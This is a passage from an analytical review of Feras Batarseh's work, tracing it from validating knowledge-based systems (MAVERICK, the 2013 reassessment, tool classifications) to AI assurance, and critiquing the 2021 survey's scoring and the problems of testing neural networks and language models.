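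The abstract of the cloud paper does not mention CommonKADS or knowledge-based systems. Batarseh had suggested in the dissertation that CBTCR could work with any type of software, and CATCR used the selection procedure without the lifecycle model that had supplied its test cases. Batarseh and colleagues argue for using fewer test cases because running them in the cloud can be slow and expensive. The missing comparison with random selection therefore matters more, because a customer who pays for each run would want to know whether CATCR finds more errors for the same money.

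## From the 2013 reassessment to AI assurance

Batarseh and Gonzalez reviewed the field in *Validation Of Knowledge-Based Systems: A Reassessment Of The Field*, which was published online in January 2013 and printed in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in April 2015. They observed that the subject had been losing importance for a decade and that research on it had fallen drastically.

They named persistent software failures as one of the main reasons. This is odd, since failures usually give people a reason to study testing more. A simpler explanation is that AI researchers had moved from hand-written rules to machine learning, in which a program derives its behavior from data. A later survey by Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, *A survey on artificial intelligence assurance* (2021), supports this. It lists 40 papers on knowledge-based systems, of which 27 date from 1985 to 1999 and 11 from 2000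 to 2009. The only two later ones are by Batarseh and Gonzalez.

In the reassessment, the two also wrote that, according to studies, the industry still lacked rigorous validation methods. Yet Batarseh had reviewed more than a dozen published methods in his dissertation. He thought some of them had failed because they required too much of knowledge engineers, who preferred something simpler. If so, the problem was getting engineers to adopt the methods, and MAVERICK, with its worksheets and hand-written test cases, does little to solve it.

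Batarseh and Gonzalez also proposed new directions for research. In the dissertation, Batarseh had argued that validation should be built into a lifecycle model because earlier tools had fallen short without one.

### The verdicts on earlier tools

The reassessment covers many of the same tools as the dissertation's second chapter, where Batarseh sorted 15 of them by supporting evidence. Experiments by the developers had confirmed the success of seven tools, while the developers of five others had offered no such proof. Nobody had tested the other three. The table gives examples from each group.

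| Tool | What it did | Evidence, according to Batarseh |
|---|---|---|
| SEEK | Compared an expert system's diagnoses with known ones and refined its rules | Successful experiments |
| SHIVA | Selected and applied a statistical measure of agreement between the system and experts | Successful experiments |
| VESA | Learned from an expert's ratings of test cases, to stand in when the expert was unavailable | Successful experiments |
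| VVR | Used some test cases to show that a conclusion was right and others to show that its opposite was wrong | No proof |
| CASE VALIDATOR | Stored test cases and results, and flagged parts of the system that no case covered | No proof |
| DIVER | Searched for inconsistencies on each turn of the spiral model | Untested |
| EITHER | Used a logical tree to find faulty rules and replacements for them | Untested |

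These verdicts record what the developers reported. Of these tools, Batarseh ran only EMBODY himself. He listed it as untested, but in the 2021 survey he and his co-authors gave the paper that introduced it a point for reporting successful results.

Batarseh's own classification does not support what he set out to show, that none of these tools had found complete success because none was fully built into a lifecycle model. DIVER was part of the spiral model, but nobody had tested it. SHIVA's developers had successful experiments, although he criticized the tool for being separate from the development process. He also wrote that KBSDLC, a lifecycle model with its own validation stage, had shown no significant success in validating systems.

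These examples cannot disprove the claim either, because the tools differ in too many other ways. A fair test, which Batarseh did not run, would apply the same validation method to the same system twice, once throughout development and once at the end, and compare the errors found and the cost.

The advice was not new. He quotes O'Keefe and colleagues' conclusion that "We should build validation into the development cycle", and in their 1993 survey O'Keefe and O'Leary had described the place of verification and validation in the lifecycle as "of prime importance".

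### A broader definition

After 2013, Batarseh turned to data science. He co-wrote a 2017 book on its use in government, and the book included some material on assurance with knowledge-based systems. In 2019 he and Ajay Kulkarni presented a workshop paper on removing bias from data and dealing with missing values. By 2021 he was at Virginia Tech, where he wrote the assurance survey with the statistician Laura Freeman and with Chih-Hao Huang of George Mason University.

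Batarseh and colleagues define AI assurance as a process "applied at all stages of the AI engineering lifecycle". This process should ensure that a system's results are valid, verified, based on data, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, and ethical in the setting where the system is used. The system should also be fair to its users and unbiased in its learning.

They call the definition generic and applicable to every kind of AI. But an expert system built from interviews, like those Batarseh had studied earlier, would be hard to call "data-driven". The definition also names goals without setting a standard for any of them.

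The definition has since grown. The *Research* page of A3 Lab, which Batarseh directs at Virginia Tech, adds that systems should be "resilient against adversaries" and "robust within [their] domain". The page cites the 2021 survey for the whole definition, but the survey's published version contains neither phrase.

Freeman and Batarseh also edited a book, *AI Assurance*. According to the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *CCI researchers write book on trusting artificial intelligence* (2023), it contains literature reviews on bias and fairness, explainable AI and outlier detection, along with new methods and case studies from fields such as healthcare and agriculture. Batarseh recommended it to policymakers as well as researchers. He and Freeman also wrote an article with three scientists from NIST, the American standards agency, about reaching a consensus on AI assurance. In it, Freeman,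 Batarseh and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers have to quantify a system's capabilities and risks in several areas, including data quality, security and explainability.

### Scoring the literature

For the 2021 survey, Batarseh and colleagues searched for work published since 1985 and scored about 240 papers. Each paper could earn one point on each of ten criteria. The table shows how they scored two of Batarseh's own papers.

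| Criterion for a point | MAVERICK article (2013) | Reassessment (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Deals specifically with AI systems | 1 | 1 |
| Describes a formal method | 1 | 0 |
| Reports successful results | 1 | 0 |
| Has a large dataset for testing | 1 | 0 |
| Could apply to large real-world systems | 1 | 0 |
| Declares success in assuring a system | 1 | 0 |
| Has no obvious limitations | 0 | 0 |
| Generalizes to other AI systems | 0 | 1 |
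| Has a real-world application | 1 | 1 |
| Compares the method with others | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

The MAVERICK article scores 7, the joint highest among the 40 papers on knowledge-based systems, which average 3.9. Some of its points seem generous, because the housing program in the dissertation was neither a large system nor a real-world application.

The criteria also favor papers that report success. Two of the ten points are given for this, and none depends on whether anyone else has confirmed the result. Papers that set out problems do badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, scored 3.

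Batarseh and colleagues concluded that the most successful methods, which they defined as those scoring 8 or more, were specific to one area of AI and one goal, but their scores give this little support. Of the 38 papers scoring that high, 11 (29%) earned the point for generality, compared with about 31% of the rest. One of the two papers with a perfect score is classed as "generic".

They also used trend lines to predict that assurance research would grow in explainable AI, computer vision and deep learning. None of the eleven trends they report is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, with p-values from 0.15 to 0.97. The historical change is clearer, with knowledge-based systems dominating the literature until the early 1990s and methods for machine learning taking over in the 2010s.

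An engineer choosing a method needs to know what it can detect, at which stage, and how reliably. The survey's total scores do not provide this information. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) says that descriptions of assurance techniques are still too inconsistent to compare, and proposes a "field guide" that would describe them all in the same format.

### What carried over from MAVERICK

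The clearest similarity is that both MAVERICK and AI assurance call for checking at every stage. The early stages offer more to test in machine learning than they did in MAVERICK, because engineers can examine a dataset for bias or gaps before training a model on it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers some evidence for starting early. It tested a framework for outside assessors and found that, when resources are short, assurance might be most valuable near the start, especially when a company is still deciding what the system is for.

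The later work also extends checking beyond the system's release. In *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance*, Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh (2021) warn that the data, the algorithm and the setting may change over time and make a system less accurate. They also note that formal test programs traditionally ended when a system entered service. MAVERICK's testing ended even earlier, when the engineer finished building the system.

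The word "context" also appears in both periods, but with different meanings. In MAVERICK it meant the current state of testing, and Batarseh and colleagues kept this meaning when they adapted the method to cloud computing. In the 2021 survey it means the setting in which a system operates, such as the place, time and users. Virginia Tech's *Feras Batarseh* profile lists "Context and Causality" among his research areas. The shared word does not show that the method survived, as the survey includes no procedure like MAVERICK's for using earlier test results to choose the next tests.

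The survey no longer gives experts the central role in validation. In it, Batarseh and his co-authors use the IEEE's definition of validation, which he had rejected in his dissertation in favor of a comparison with experts. They also suggest comparing a system's predictions with what actually happened, which, where possible, avoids treating a fallible expert as the standard of truth. *HydroVision* (2025), which Batarseh worked on, is about using computer vision to estimate properties of surface water, and a laboratory can check such an estimate by measuring a sample.

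However, laboratories cannot measure whether a decision is ethical, so Batarseh and colleagues still want people to judge ethics, fairness and safety, usually with help from experts in other fields. In 2023, Batarseh also co-wrote a survey on human involvement in the assurance of computer vision.

These added aims correct a weakness in the earlier definition. If a housing official routinely gives worse homes to applicants from one neighborhood, an expert system that copies the official's decisions exactly is valid under the dissertation's definition. It fails the 2021 definition because it is unfair to its users. But an engineer would still have to decide how to measure unfairness and what to do if a fairer system were less accurate. Batarseh and colleagues accept that such trade-offs depend on the field. They say, for example, that trustworthiness matters more in healthcare than in forecasting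 a company's revenue.

The early papers had little documented influence on the later work. In the survey's text, Batarseh and colleagues cite the MAVERICK article only for a statement about how inference engines create new rules. They cite the reassessment as an earlier review and as an example of the search for generic methods. They never name MAVERICK, and they present incremental testing as a lesson from "classical engineering approaches". They describe CommonKADS as a popular way to develop and test intelligent systems, although Batarseh had earlier written that it lacked testing.

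Batarseh's institute also presents the later work as a fresh start. The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *CCI Researchers Building Trust in AI* calls AI assurance a "relatively new field" and credits Freeman and Batarseh with writing its definition. The page does not mention expert systems.

### Systems without readable rules

Much of the early work depends on having rules that people can read. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and usually no single weight stands for a fact that an expert could check. So an anomaly checker has no rules to compare, and a knowledge engineer cannot find the "guilty" rule and rewrite it. To correct a wrong answer, engineers usually have to retrain the network with different data or a different training method.

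This also makes it harder to avoid rerunning test cases. In a rule base, an engineer can often work out which cases a new rule affects and skip the others that have already passed. Retraining can change all of a network's weights, so any case that passed before might now fail.

It is also risky to let a few test cases stand for many similar inputs, as the framework of Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel does, because a neural network may not treat similar inputs alike. A tiny change to an image can change the network's answer. Attackers can exploit this, and Batarseh and colleagues list it among the known problems that assurance must address.

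Their main response to unreadable models is explainable AI, which is meant to identify how a system reached its results. One technique they describe, layer-wise relevance propagation, estimates how much each layer and neuron contributed to an answer. This can help an engineer notice that a network is relying on the wrong part of an image. But it explains only one answer at a time, while a rule covers every case that meets its conditions. A3 Lab still lists explainability and trustworthiness among the "serious show-stopper problems" in its field.

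Sometimes there is also no agreed answer to test against. A program that sorts customers without predefined groups may produce several reasonable results. For such cases, Batarseh and colleagues recommend more attention to bias in the data, the choice of input variables, and hypothesis testing. These checks are useful but indirect, since a program can still produce useless groups from good data.

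The difficulty is greater for systems built on large language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses that use such systems, nobody can verify that the systems are correct in the classical sense, and testers can only become more confident in them. This leaves open how much confidence is enough. In the dissertation, Batarseh wrote that a well-defined lifecycle model would "definitely" help engineers decide when to stop validating. Ten years later, he and his co-authors listed when to stop testing among the questions researchers still had to answer.
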